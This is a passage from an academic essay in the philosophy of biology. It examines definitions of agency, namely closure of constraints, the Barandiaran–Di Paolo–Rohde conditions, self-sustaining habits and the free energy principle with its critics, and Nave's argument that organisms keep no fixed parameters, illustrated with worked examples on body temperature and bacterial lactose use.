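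Closure should also show where one organism stops and the next begins, because the system consists of everything in the closed set and the rest is environment. But when two symbiotic cells each make something the other needs, their constraints form a single closed set, and the pair would count as one system. Montévil and Mossio suggest measuring a tendency to closure instead. An investigator marks out a small volume inside one cell, enlarges it steadily and counts the dependencies between constraints that fall inside it. The count rises as the volume fills the first cell, then levels off, which marks the cell's boundary, and rises again when the volume reaches the second cell.

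The investigator needs some idea of where the cells are to choose the starting volume. This is a minor problem for a biologist with a microscope, but it weakens the claim that self-producing systems set their own boundaries. In hard cases, the boundary depends partly on how the investigator counts the dependencies, even though the dependencies exist whether or not anyone counts them.

### The 2009 definition in full

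Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde combined closure, precariousness and adaptivity in a single definition six years before Montévil and Mossio's paper, using processes where Montévil and Mossio use constraints. By a coupling they mean the ways a system and its environment affect each other. A system S is an agent with respect to a particular coupling if and only if it meets the following conditions.

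1. S is an open autonomous system.
   - S is a network of processes. Each depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, and each would tend to run down if cut off from the rest.
   - The environment of S consists of the outside processes that can affect S and that S affects.
   - S depends on certain conditions, which follow from what S is, and these depend in turn on the environment.
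2. S modulates the coupling adaptively.
   - To modulate the coupling is to change, from within S, the constraints that determine how S and the environment affect each other.
   - The change is adaptive if it contributes to maintaining some of the processes that make up S.

The three conditions from the first section (individuality, an active source of interaction, and a norm) are supposed to follow from the definition. The network gives the system its individuality. The second part of the definition makes the system an active source of interaction. The system has a norm because the network can fail and depends on outside conditions.

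Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must mark itself off as an individual, because of the regress of observers described in the first section. A table, pen, lamp and computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Gravity holds a planetary system together, but astronomers decide by convention what belongs to it. Barandiaran and colleagues think that most robots are individuals only in these two weak senses, since something holds their parts together and a designer finds the whole useful.

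The regress shows only that some systems must have an identity that nobody assigned, not that every agent must. If nobody else has to assign a person's identity, she can assign one to a chess program by picking it out as a single system, and the regress stops with her. To rule out the program as an agent, one has to add that an agent's identity must come from its own activity, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

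An agent does things, whereas other objects only undergo them, a difference called *interactional asymmetry*. In some cases, the difference is whether the system supplies the energy for what happens. A cell supplies it when it pumps ions across its membrane, but not when it swells and bursts as water seeps in. An agent need not supply most of the energy, however. A gliding bird directs its flight with small wing movements while the wind does nearly all the work, yet gliding somewhere is surely something the bird does.

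A second proposal is to identify the source of activity statistically, by checking whether changes in the system precede and predict changes in the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues compare a diver with someone who falls off a cliff. Apart from a split second at the edge, gravity and air resistance govern both falls in the same way. A statistical test would probably not distinguish the dive from the accident without data from a large number of nearly identical cases of each.

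Their own solution is modulation, which they write as

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S and E now stand for the states of the agent and the environment, and Q for all the conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because each side influences the other. In the third, only the agent changes some of the conditions, p, during some period T. The diver uses leg muscles to leave solid ground and enter free fall, after which gravity causes the descent. The bird changes the angle of its wings. Neither has to control the movement all the time or supply all the energy for it.

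Barandiaran and colleagues admit to a weakness in this formalism. The person building the model often decides whether something counts as a condition that the agent changes or as just one more variable in the coupling.

Normativity requires a norm that comes from the system's own precariousness, so a designer's performance target doesn't qualify. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency.

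### Four systems under the definition

Barandiaran and colleagues apply their conditions to a gas in a container and to a cell through which water passes by osmosis. The gas is not an individual, because only the container gives it limits. The cell is an individual and may even benefit from the osmosis, but it isn't the source of the flow. Barandiaran and colleagues do not discuss pendulums, thermostats or hurricanes. The table applies their conditions to these three systems and, for comparison, to the bacterium.

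| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | A norm of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No: its rod and weight do not sustain each other | No: it cannot change how gravity acts on it | No |
| Thermostat | No: a factory made its parts, which last when it is switched off | In a weak sense: it switches the heater | No: its owner chose the target |
| Hurricane | Arguably: its inflow and updraught sustain each other | Disputed | Only if it is an individual |
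| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pendulum meets none of the conditions for agency. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) uses coupled pendulums as an example of systems that affect each other but cannot actively change their relation to their environment. The thermostat can make such a change, because switching a heater on alters the conditions under which the room gains heat, and the gliding bird shows that the energy for the change may come from elsewhere. The thermostat is still not an agent, because it has no part in making or sustaining itself, so nothing about it sets the temperature it ought to maintain.

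The hurricane is the hardest case to classify. The air rising near its centre draws in more air over the warm sea, and each flow would die down without the other, so the hurricane seems to be a precarious network. It also affects its own supply of heat, because stronger winds make more water evaporate. If that counts as modulating the coupling, the hurricane meets the second part of the definition as well, since the extra evaporation helps to maintain it. If it is only an ordinary effect of one variable on another, the hurricane doesn't meet that part. We can't tell from the definition which reading is right, for the reason Barandiaran and colleagues concede.

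Di Paolo's version of adaptivity is stricter and excludes the hurricane more clearly, because a hurricane does nothing different when it heads for cold water that will destroy it. The 2009 definition requires only that a change *contribute* to keeping some process going, and should probably have kept his requirement that the system respond to where it is heading. Closure of constraints might also exclude the hurricane, but this is less certain. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, think closure is very unlikely outside biology, but describe the status of self-organising physical systems as controversial.

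The bacterium in *Defining Agency* meets the paper's standard for agency only on the condition that its swimming depends on its metabolism. In *Escherichia coli*, the species that biologists know best, receptors control swimming without first detecting what a chemical does for the cell. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed rule, whatever state the agent is in, acts on the agent like an outside constraint, and they list reflexes that work this way as an open problem. Some of the most familiar bacterial behaviour may therefore fall short of the paper's standard. This behaviour usually helps the cell, but the match between attractant and benefit is explained by natural selection, with little part played by the cell's present condition.

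### Habits that sustain themselves

Barandiaran and colleagues deny that their definition of agency is just a definition of life with movement added, although all the examples that have met it so far are alive, which suggests that it is. They hold that being alive is sufficient for agency, at least in living things that have to regulate their dealings with the environment, but not necessary. They define agency by processes, not chemistry, which leaves room for the self-sustaining habits they used to answer the exam example.

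Engineers have a practical reason to hope that this is right, since Kiverstein and colleagues report that artificial agents that physically produce themselves have proved difficult to build. In 2003, Di Paolo proposed building robots whose *behaviour* sustains itself instead. The robot's body would be ordinary metal, but its patterns of perceiving and moving would last only as long as the robot kept using them.

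A habit helps sustain itself, because each performance makes the next one more likely. If the person stops for long enough, the habit fades. *Attention is all they need* (2024) describes habits as patterns that depend on the conditions of their own performance, including a fairly stable environment. A habit of cycling to work needs a bicycle, a road and a job, as well as a brain shaped by earlier rides.

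Egbert and Barandiaran turned this idea into a simulated robot in 2014. The robot's controller works roughly as follows.

1. As the robot moves, the controller stores records. Each contains a combination of sensor and motor values, and the way the motor values were changing at the time.
2. When the robot comes near a stored combination, the record pushes the motors to change as they did before.
3. Every record steadily loses weight, and regains it while the robot is near the combination it holds. If w is the weight, then dw/dt = −1 + r, where r is large nearby and close to zero elsewhere.

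Suppose r is 10 near a record and 0 everywhere else. The record then keeps its weight only if the robot spends at least a tenth of its time nearby. A loop of behaviour that repeatedly takes the robot through the same combinations maintains the records that produce it. If something blocks this precarious loop for long enough, the records fade and the behaviour disappears, but the robot itself stays intact.

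Egbert later applied the 2009 definition to structures in this kind of simulation. Egbert argued that some of them qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to environmental changes in ways that help them last. To work out what kind of adaptation this is, Egbert compared it with bacterial swimming that depends on metabolism and swimming that doesn't. The comparison matters because, in Barandiaran and colleagues' view, a response is fully the agent's own only if it depends on the agent's own condition.

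The robot in this work had a body, sensors and a motor from the start. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) describes an attempt to do without them. A cellular automaton is a grid in which each cell repeatedly updates its value from those of its neighbours. The researchers searched for update rules under which compact patterns would form, move and stay intact when they hit obstacles. A pattern's only sensors are the cells at its edge, and it can react to a collision only through the local rules that hold it together, so its body and its behaviour are the same process. A robot's body, by contrast, normally persists regardless of what its controller does.

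These models make it plausible that something without metabolism can keep itself going. Whether it also has goals is a separate question. *Attention is all they need* notes that each habit has its own norm and can conflict with the larger network it belongs to. Each cigarette a smoker lights helps sustain her habit but harms her lungs. If every self-sustaining pattern sets its own norm, a person contains a great many norms, and the definition gives no way to tell which of them are hers.

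The usual answer is to look at the whole network of habits. The book chapter *Sensorimotor agency* proposes that a network of precarious patterns of perception and action, each helping to stabilise the others, can satisfy the conditions for agency. *Transforming Agency* (2024), which uses the same three conditions to argue that language models are not agents, describes a person's sense of agency as the sense of a network of habits asserting its own identity. On this view, smoking is a bad habit if it threatens to break up the rest of the smoker's life.

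This helps with conflicts between habits but not with ordinary goals. Someone who plays chess every evening and nearly always loses can have a thriving habit and an otherwise orderly life, yet she fails most evenings by her own standard, because she is trying to win. Self-maintenance gives her a norm for whether she keeps playing, but not for whether a move was good. A defender could say that winning supports her idea of herself as a player. That may be true of some people, but she may be happy to lose and still be trying to win. This defence saves premise 3 only if a person has something at stake in every goal.

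### Does persistence set a norm?

A more basic objection applies even to the bacterium. The fact that a system keeps itself going doesn't show that it *ought* to, or that continuing is good for it. Rivers also continue, and nobody thinks a river has failed when it dries up.

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, develop the objection from within the tradition of autopoiesis. They compare Maturana's later work with that of enactivists such as Di Paolo, who hold that an organism's activity gives its surroundings meaning. Both sides agree that an organism's movements and what it senses affect each other. For Maturana, this loop runs through the environment and has no beginning, end or direction, except to an observer who chooses a starting point. Villalobos and Ward compare it to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, doesn't point anywhere, so the loop cannot be what directs an organism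 towards its food.

Enactivists reply that an organism responds to some parts of its surroundings and not others. Sugar matters to a bacterium, for example, but most other molecules don't. Villalobos and Ward point out that a candle flame is selective too. It needs oxygen to keep burning and argon makes no difference to it, but we do not say that the flame seeks or values oxygen. They argue that if neither the loop nor the selectiveness creates a norm on its own, enactivists need to explain why the two together would.

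The argument from the circle is the weaker half, because it shows only that one can't locate a direction in the sequence of sensing and moving. Barandiaran and colleagues instead draw their boundary by asking which processes depend on which. A bacterium starves without sugar, but the sugar doesn't need the bacterium. This one-way dependence distinguishes the organism from its surroundings without an observer's help. But a flame depends on oxygen in the same way, so the test doesn't separate organisms from flames.

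The enactivists' main reply is precariousness. Jonas, on whom they rely, wrote that a metabolising thing lasts because it keeps doing what it must do to exist, unlike a stone, which lasts by inertia. This creates a difference between success and failure that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

Precariousness alone doesn't answer Villalobos and Ward, because a candle flame is precarious too. It melts the wax and draws in the air that keep it burning, and it goes out if it stops doing either. The reply also needs adaptivity. A bacterium can change what it does when its sugar is running out, while a flame short of oxygen just shrinks.

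An engineer could add a metal strip that bends as the flame cools and opens a vent to let in more air. The flame and strip together would then reverse the flame's decline, but the strip would last without the flame, so the pair would still lack closure. The engineer could go further, with a strip that corrodes unless the flame keeps it hot and a flame that makes its own wax. Each addition would make the device more like a cell, but Villalobos and Ward could ask each time how one more causal link had turned a process into something with a norm.

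No single link seems to be enough to give a system a norm. A system has a norm, in the sense required for the survival argument, if its workings both depend on a certain outcome and respond to threats to that outcome. A cell meets both conditions, unlike an ordinary candle. Having such a norm is enough for premise 2, which requires only that failure make a difference to the system itself, but not for the enactivists' larger claim that the world has meaning for a bacterium. A system can respond to a danger, and cease to exist when the response fails, without the danger mattering to it as danger matters to us.

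## The free energy principle: existing as staying in likely states

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, used statistics to explain how things persist. His free energy principle began as a theory of the brain, and he later extended it to anything that lasts. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what a thing must be doing, given that it exists, whereas biologists often ask what it must do in order to exist. Their answer is roughly that it stays in the states that are likely for it and drifts back towards them after a disturbance.

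This suggests another reading of premise 4, in which the invariant is a probability distribution. The system's state keeps changing, but the odds of finding it in any particular state stay the same. Friston and colleagues call the free energy principle "(almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action, which physicists use to derive equations of motion but do not expect to test on its own.

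### Likely states and surprisal

The steady-state version of the principle takes four steps.

1. The system changes partly by rule and partly by chance: dx/dt = f(x) + ω. Here x is its state, f(x) is the average rate and direction of change in that state, and ω stands for random fluctuations, whose strength is Γ.
2. Nobody can predict the exact path of such a system, but one can calculate how the probability of each state changes over time. Suppose these probabilities eventually stop changing. They then form a steady-state distribution, p(x). Friston and colleagues hold that a thing exists over some period only if its distribution stays steady for that period.
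3. Each state has a surprisal, J(x) = −ln p(x), which is high for unlikely states. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.
4. Random fluctuations tend to spread the system over more and more states. The distribution can stay steady only if something opposes the spreading, so the average motion must include a drift towards likelier states. If Γ is constant, this drift is −Γ∇J(x), where ∇J is the slope of surprisal.

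The system may also circulate among equally likely states, which leaves the distribution unchanged. Physicists call a steady state with such circulation a nonequilibrium steady state. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) explains that a system at equilibrium has detailed balance, meaning that every change happens as often as its reverse. A living body is far from equilibrium, since it turns food into waste and never the other way round.

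### Body temperature as an example

Suppose a person's temperature x returns to 37 °C at a rate proportional to its distance from 37, while small random influences keep disturbing it:

dx/dt = −k(x − 37) + ω

The steady-state distribution is then a normal distribution with mean 37 and variance Γ/k. If its standard deviation is 0.2 °C, the surprisal of a reading x exceeds that of 37 by

J(x) − J(37) = (x − 37)² / (2 × 0.2²)

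The table assumes that k is 1 per hour, which makes Γ equal to 0.04.

| Temperature (°C) | Standard deviations from 37 | Extra surprisal (nats) | Slope of surprisal (nats per °C) | Pull towards 37 (°C per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 37.4 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 38 | 5 | 12.5 | 25 | 1 |
| 39 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 2 |

A reading of 38 has 12.5 nats more surprisal than a reading of 37, so readings near 37 are about 270,000 times as likely as readings near 38. The pull is always 0.04 times the slope, as step 4 requires.

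Sweating and widened blood vessels produce the pull that cools the body. The pull and the fluctuations together produce the distribution of temperatures, and surprisal describes that distribution, so the body does not cool down because 38 is surprising. If the pull were half as strong, the body would regulate its temperature less well, yet 38 would be less surprising, because the variance would double and a reading of 38 would carry only 6.25 extra nats.

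Surprisal is also a poor measure of danger. In this model 39 °C is very improbable, yet a patient can come through a fever of 39 °C unharmed. The distribution also has no edge corresponding to the limit of the viability region, and a system with this steady state always comes back, however far it strays. At 27 °C the model's pull is 10 °C per hour, stronger than at any temperature in the table, whereas a real body that cold has usually stopped shivering and may soon die.

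### The Markov blanket

Friston and colleagues separate a system from its surroundings by sorting all the variables into four groups. External states influence sensory states, which influence internal states. Internal states influence active states, which influence external states. The sensory and active states together form the Markov blanket. In a single-celled organism, they treat the cell's surface as sensory and the protein filaments underneath it, which move the cell, as active.

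Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

Internal and external states are still correlated for someone who doesn't know the state of the blanket, because both vary with it. Suppose that when the blanket has the value b, the most likely internal state is b/2 and the most likely external state is 2b. The most likely external state is then always four times the most likely internal state, and an observer who knew this could estimate the external state from the internal one. Friston and colleagues therefore describe the internal state as encoding a belief about the external state, where "belief" means only a probability distribution. As the blanket changes, the internal state changes with it, so it looks as if it is inferring the external state.

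The construction is symmetrical. As Friston and colleagues point out, one can swap the labels and describe the outside as inferring the inside in the same way. We therefore cannot tell from the mathematics alone which side is the organism.

### Variational free energy

The principle's name comes from a method that statisticians use for hard problems of inference. To find the surprisal of an observation, one has to add up the contributions of every hidden cause that might have produced it, which is often impossible in practice. Statisticians instead choose a manageable distribution q as a guess about the hidden causes and calculate its variational free energy:

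F = D(q, p) + J

J is the surprisal of the observation, and p is the correct distribution of the hidden causes given that observation. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the correct distribution. D is zero when they match and never negative, so F is never less than the surprisal. F is useful because one can calculate it without knowing D or J separately. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) notes that F is not a quantity of energy, despite its name.

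Suppose an observation has a surprisal of 2 nats, and the correct distribution gives one cause an 80% chance and another 20%. A guess of 50% for each diverges from the correct distribution by 0.22 nats, so F is 2.22 nats. Improving the guess can bring F down to 2 but no lower. To reduce F further, an organism needs a less surprising observation, which it might get by moving.

In the steady-state version, however, Friston and colleagues define q as the correct distribution, so D is always zero and F equals the surprisal. They acknowledge that this differs from statistics, where minimising F reduces only D. They ask whether talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing", and answer that the most likely paths of the internal and active states match those of a Bayesian filter, a standard engineering method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy signals.

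Scientists can use the match to simulate such systems, but it does not show that anything inside them computes an estimate. Van Es (2020) argues in *Living models or life modelled?* that the models should be treated as tools that scientists use to study organisms.

### Are Markov blankets real boundaries?

A Markov blanket can show where an organism ends only if it exists in the world as well as in a model. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), Bruineberg and colleagues accept blankets as a modelling tool but deny that the mathematics alone justifies treating them as the physical boundaries of living things. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term for the set of variables in a statistical model that contains all the information the model can provide about some other variable. Which variables belong to the set depends on what the modeller has included. In a model of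 outside air, skin and core temperature, the skin can be a blanket for the core. If the model also includes the air a person breathes in, which cools the core through the lungs, the skin is no longer enough. Gomez-Marin writes more bluntly that "Life can't live in a map" in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, a commentary on their article.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reject the charge that they have confused a map with the territory. They argue that the principle is a scientist's model of systems that behave as if they were modelling their surroundings, which keeps the two levels of model distinct. This is a fair defence of the as-if description. But Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer's help, and an as-if description does not show that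 a system does this.

Other critics found faults in the mathematics. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that different papers defined the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways. Some definitions concern which states directly influence which, others concern probabilities, and a system can satisfy one kind without satisfying the other. Even if inside and outside interact only through the blanket, both may carry traces of its earlier states, so knowing its present state doesn't make them independent. Biehl and colleagues also gave counterexamples to a central step in Friston's original argument, which rewrites the system's motion as a descent on free energy. They concluded that the Bayesian interpretation did not have enough support. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free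 energy principle?*, examined simple linear systems and found that blankets were hard to construct and that the slope of free energy gave little information about how the systems moved.

Friston's collaborators have accepted some of this. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, disagree with parts of Aguilera and colleagues' analysis but say it helped clarify what the principle covers. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, advise researchers to stop citing the derivation that Biehl and colleagues criticised, and say that newer work has replaced it. They regard the linear systems as too small to be a fair test. They report that in many kinds of random system, the probability of finding at least an approximate blanket approaches one as the number of variables grows. A teaspoon of water contains about 10²³ molecules,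 so most physical systems are large enough.

That result keeps the principle general but makes blankets less useful for identifying boundaries. If almost every large system contains them, finding one in an organism gives little reason to think that it marks the organism's boundary.

### The pendulum and the stone

The main objection to the principle is that it fits anything stable. An overdamped pendulum, such as one hanging in thick oil, returns to rest without swinging past it. Let θ be its angle from the vertical. Near rest, and with small vibrations to disturb it, the pendulum obeys

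dθ/dt = −kθ + ω

This is the equation for body temperature with θ in place of x − 37, so the equation alone does not distinguish a mammal from this system. If the vibrations give θ a standard deviation of 0.2°, an angle of 1° has 12.5 nats more surprisal than 0°, and the pull back to the vertical is proportional to the slope of surprisal.

One response is to require a nonequilibrium steady state, which involves circulation among states. This excludes the pendulum and the temperature model, because a single variable cannot circulate. The whole body meets the requirement because it contains many processes that run in one direction, but a hurricane also meets it because its winds circulate.

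Ramstead and colleagues instead distinguish systems to which the principle applies "vacuously" from those for which it is informative. They accept that it applies vacuously to very simple systems, such as damped springs, because the most likely external state never changes and the internal state has nothing to track. It becomes informative when the external state changes and the internal state tracks it. This excludes the pendulum from the informative cases, but not a stone, whose interior warms and cools with the air around it. In an online debate, Roman Leventov, a defender of the principle, accepted that by this standard a stone's temperature is an inference about the temperature outside.

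Ramstead and colleagues accept that the principle applies to stones, at least over some periods. They also say that it does not usefully distinguish real cognition from dynamics that merely look cognitive, and they count this as an advantage. In their view, insisting on such a distinction means believing in a kind of *élan vital*, the special life force that some biologists once thought set organisms apart from the rest of nature.

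The accusation is unfair to many people who want to draw a line. A clock and a heap of brass obey the same physics, yet only the clock keeps time, and explaining the difference doesn't require a timekeeping force. Closure of constraints is likewise a claim about how physical parts depend on one another. Ramstead and colleagues have good grounds for saying that cognition involves no special physics, but this implies only that the free energy principle doesn't mark a difference in organisation, not that there is no difference worth marking.

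### Active inference and the thermostat

Some advocates look for the difference in active inference, a theory of how agents choose what to do. It adds two assumptions to the free energy principle, with which writers often confuse it. The agent has beliefs about the future, including a distribution over the observations it prefers, and it selects the actions with the lowest *expected* free energy. This quantity measures how badly an action's predicted results fit the agent's preferences and how much uncertainty they involve. Ramstead and colleagues caution that, unlike variational free energy, it is not a bound on surprisal.

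Suppose a woman's temperature is 36.6 °C and her preferred distribution is the one in the temperature example. She predicts that in an hour she will be at 36.4 °C if she sits still and 36.9 °C if she puts on a coat. Under her preferences, 36.4 °C carries 4.5 nats more surprisal than 37 °C, and 36.9 °C carries only 0.125 nats more, so if she is equally certain of both predictions, she puts on the coat. She is now comparing two predicted temperatures, whereas the pull in the original equation depended only on her present one. The preferences need not concern survival, so the same method would work for a chess program whose preferred distribution gave high probability to positions in which it had won.

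Steven Byrnes (2023), a physicist by training who works on AI safety, argues against both ideas in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He argues that the principle cannot imply anything specific about organisms, because it is true by definition of whatever maintains itself. Friston's followers sometimes write that agents learn a model of their environment to minimise free energy. Byrnes responds with the example of a very simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment. It would have no use for learning, yet the principle would still apply to it.

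In the comments, Byrnes asked Leventov for an example of something that has homeostasis but is not an active inference agent, expecting the answer to be a room with a thermostat and a heater. Leventov replied that calling the thermostat an active inference agent would be unhelpful but not incorrect, since active inference generalises feedback control. He compared it to calling a group in algebra a semigroup, which is accurate but leaves out the further conditions that make it a group.

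Byrnes thinks the label's unhelpfulness is reason enough to drop it. He asks what would happen if the thermostat's spring were sticky, or if two thermostats both had to switch on before the heater would start. People who think in terms of feedback can answer easily, but he doubts anyone could by thinking of the room as "predicting" its temperature. He also imagines a lizard whose brain keeps it warm by running a textbook reinforcement-learning algorithm, and argues that naming the algorithm explains more than saying the lizard predicts a constant body temperature. Leventov agrees that naming the algorithm is more precise, but values a vocabulary that also covers agents built in quite different ways. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* finds some of Byrnes's points valid but none strong enough to justify abandoning the principle.

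Leventov's answer about the thermostat is hard to reconcile with his own account of active inference. He says active inference makes two extra assumptions, beliefs about the future and a choice of actions, but a strip of metal that bends in the cold and closes a switch doesn't forecast anything or compare options. He could reply that the thermostat's setting *is* its belief about the future, but Byrnes objects to this usage because it puts a thermostat in the same class as a supercomputer that forecasts the weather.

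So the answer to Byrnes's question depends on what counts as a belief about the future. If having such a belief requires representing possible futures and choosing between them, homeostasis without active inference is common, as in thermostats and Ashby's homeostat. If any built-in tendency counts as a belief, it is impossible, but only because the definition of active inference then includes every feedback device.

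Byrnes also objects that active inference fails to distinguish wanting from expecting, although people often want what they do not expect. A defender could use the example of the woman with the coat to distinguish them, since her preferred distribution is separate from her forecasts. But then the preferred distribution is effectively a goal, and the theory needs a further account of what makes it hers.

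### Consequences for the survival argument

The free energy principle offers a reading of premise 4 that has some content. An investigator can describe a probability distribution without first naming the system it belongs to, and a steady distribution allows more variation than a fixed value or Ashby's strict limits. Critics doubt that organisms have a steady state. Friston's group now also has a version based on the probabilities of whole paths.

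It gives much less support to the rest of the argument. Premise 3 requires a system's existence to depend on what the system does. Friston and colleagues reason in the other direction, from a thing's existence to a description of its motion. They can describe a pendulum's return to rest in this way, even though the pendulum would still exist if it hung at an angle.

Another conclusion of the survival argument is that an agent keeps something invariant *by its own activity*. In the temperature equation, k represents the combined effect of sweating, shivering and the rest of the body's work, while in the pendulum's equation it represents gravity and the resistance of the oil. The steady-state distribution depends on how strong the pull is relative to the fluctuations and is the same whether the system or its surroundings supply the pull.

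The survival argument gives only a necessary condition for agency, so the pendulum does not refute it. But if Ramstead and colleagues are right that no line separates cognition from mere dynamics, premise 1 no longer picks out a special class of systems, and the conclusion applies to everything that lasts. An investigator who finds a steady distribution in an unfamiliar system knows that the system is stable but still has to find out what keeps it stable.

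## Organisms that may keep no parameter fixed

In the temperature model, the distribution kept its shape because the set point of 37 °C and the strength of the pull toward it never changed. Nave (2022), in the philosophy doctoral thesis *Every body’s gotta eat*, denies that organisms have any such constants. On this view, a living thing can survive a change in any parameter or law that describes it. Nave's later book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025), is an extended critique of the free energy principle. If Nave is right, premise 4 is doubtful for organisms, which were supposed to be its best examples.

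### No final level

Nave argues in four steps against the claim that an organism exists only as long as it keeps to one distribution.

1. A distribution is sure to stay steady only if the equation behind it stays the same, including its parameters and its list of variables.
2. An organism's parameters change during its life. A defender can absorb any particular change by treating the parameter as one more variable and adding a higher-order equation to govern it.
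3. This saves the claim only if the process ends at some equation that never changes.
4. In an organism no level is final. If an equation is specific enough to pick out this organism, some event could alter it without killing the organism.

Fever shows how a defender absorbs a change. Replace the constant 37 in the temperature model with a variable set point, s:

dx/dt = −k(x − s) + ω

ds/dt = −c(s − 37 − 2I)

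I is 1 during an infection and 0 otherwise. The set point now rises towards 39 °C during the infection and returns to 37 °C afterwards, while k, c and the numbers in the second equation stay constant. If old age slows the fever response, c changes too, and the defender needs a third equation to describe it.

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster called a machine trivial if the same input always gives the same output, as when each key of a simple electronic keyboard always plays the same note. A computer is non-trivial because its response also depends on what is in its memory. But the rules by which its memory changes are fixed, so the search for a constant rule succeeds. Nave calls any system a machine if this search succeeds at some level, however high. Complexity alone therefore doesn't distinguish organisms from machines, and the argument depends on step 4.

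### New parts in the same arrangement

Cells replace their materials quickly. Nave cites an estimate that the slime mould *Dictyostelium* renews its entire membrane every 4 to 10 minutes. Proteins in a non-dividing mammalian cell last about two days, and the human body replaces about 0.2 per cent of its cell mass each day.

These figures are awkward for Friston's 2013 claim that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket because its molecules disperse almost at once. His model of a system that does have one was the cell, whose membrane also loses its molecules, though more slowly.

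These cases are weak evidence against premise 4, however. A car with new wheels is still the same car, and the slime mould's membrane still separates inside from outside after all its molecules have been replaced. Maturana and Varela allowed for complete replacement from the start. Nave accepts that a defender can describe the organism by the roles its parts play and ignore what they are made of, although this leaves out the fact that a cell, unlike a car, depends on having its material replaced. Refuting the claim that organisms keep a fixed organisation requires a case in which the roles change as well.

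### A new source of food

*E. coli* normally lives on glucose. When glucose runs low and lactose is available, the bacterium switches on a set of genes called the lac operon and makes the enzymes for digesting lactose. A biologist who had watched it only on glucose would have assigned lactose digestion a probability of zero.

A defender can account for this change by describing two modes and the rates of switching between them. Suppose a cell on glucose switches to lactose at a rate of 0.1 per hour, and a cell on lactose switches back at 0.3 per hour. In the long run, the cell spends 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, of its time on lactose. If it starts on glucose, its probability of being on lactose gets close to 25% within about ten hours.

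If both rates were a thousand times lower, the long-run share would still be 25%, but a day after starting on glucose the cell would have only about a 0.2% chance of being on lactose. That chance would take more than a year to get close to 25%. The philosophers Matteo Colombo and Patricia Palacios raised the difficulty in 2021 that an organism may die long before its behaviour settles into the distribution that is supposed to define it.

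Ramstead and colleagues have suggested applying the principle to a whole species as well as to its members. For example, a steady share of all *E. coli* may be living on lactose at any moment. Nave replies that some species don't have a stable distribution of states either. The distribution for human beings changed within the lifetime of Nave's great-grandmother. When she was born, nobody could be several miles above the Atlantic, but by her ninetieth birthday plenty of people were.

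In the most important case, Nave imagines a bacterium that lacks one of the genes it needs to digest lactose and acquires it during its life, from a virus or from a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. Before it acquired the gene, lactose digestion had no place in a description of that bacterium or its species. Afterwards it does, yet nobody would say that the bacterium had died and another had replaced it. The mechanism is real, and antibiotic resistance often spreads between living bacteria in this way.

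The case counts against a fixed distribution and a fixed equation, but not against Ashby's limits. The gene gives the bacterium a new way to keep its internal acidity and energy supply within bounds, but the bounds themselves can stay the same.

### Could a biologist list the possibilities in advance?

A gene of 1,000 bases has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰². Because that number is finite, a modeller could in principle include every sequence in the list of possible states from the start. The bacterium's new gene would then move it to another state within a fixed space.

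Nave answers that a genetic sequence doesn't determine what it will do for the organism. The new gene makes lactose into food only if the cell already has the other genes it needs, and it helps the cell colonise a mammal's gut only if there are mammals. Similarly, bony fins led to walking because some animals that had them came to live near dry land. Nave follows the theorists Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman in saying that such causes enable new possibilities without entailing any particular result. They were writing mainly about evolution, and Nave extends the point to individual lives.

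By contrast, a pendulum's state is its angle and speed, and a physicist can work out in advance what will happen if someone pushes it or lengthens the string. Any other event either moves it to another combination of angle and speed or destroys it. Nave claims that nobody could list an organism's possible futures by studying the organism alone, but grants that someone who knew the state of the whole world might be able to predict its future. According to Nave, chance does not explain this difference. An engineer cannot predict when a stray particle will strike a transistor, but can work out what the circuit would do if one did.

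I think this contrast depends partly on how people decide what counts as the same thing. If someone hinges a second arm to a pendulum's bob, it swings in ways that the old equation rules out, and we call it a different system, a double pendulum. A house can gain rooms, electric wiring and solar panels over a century, and we still call it the same house, although no description from its first year covered what it would become. So the ability to change in unforeseen ways doesn't set organisms apart. A more promising difference is who or what makes the change, since builders extend the house, whereas the bacterium's own ribosomes turn the new gene into working enzymes.

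### Do the limits move too?

Refuting the fixed-range reading of premise 4 requires separate counterexamples. Nave points to embryos, to the roughly 500 species of fish that can change sex, and to solitary grasshoppers that turn into swarming locusts with different bodies and habits. These changes are large, but they don't by themselves show that a quantity that would once have been lethal has become harmless.

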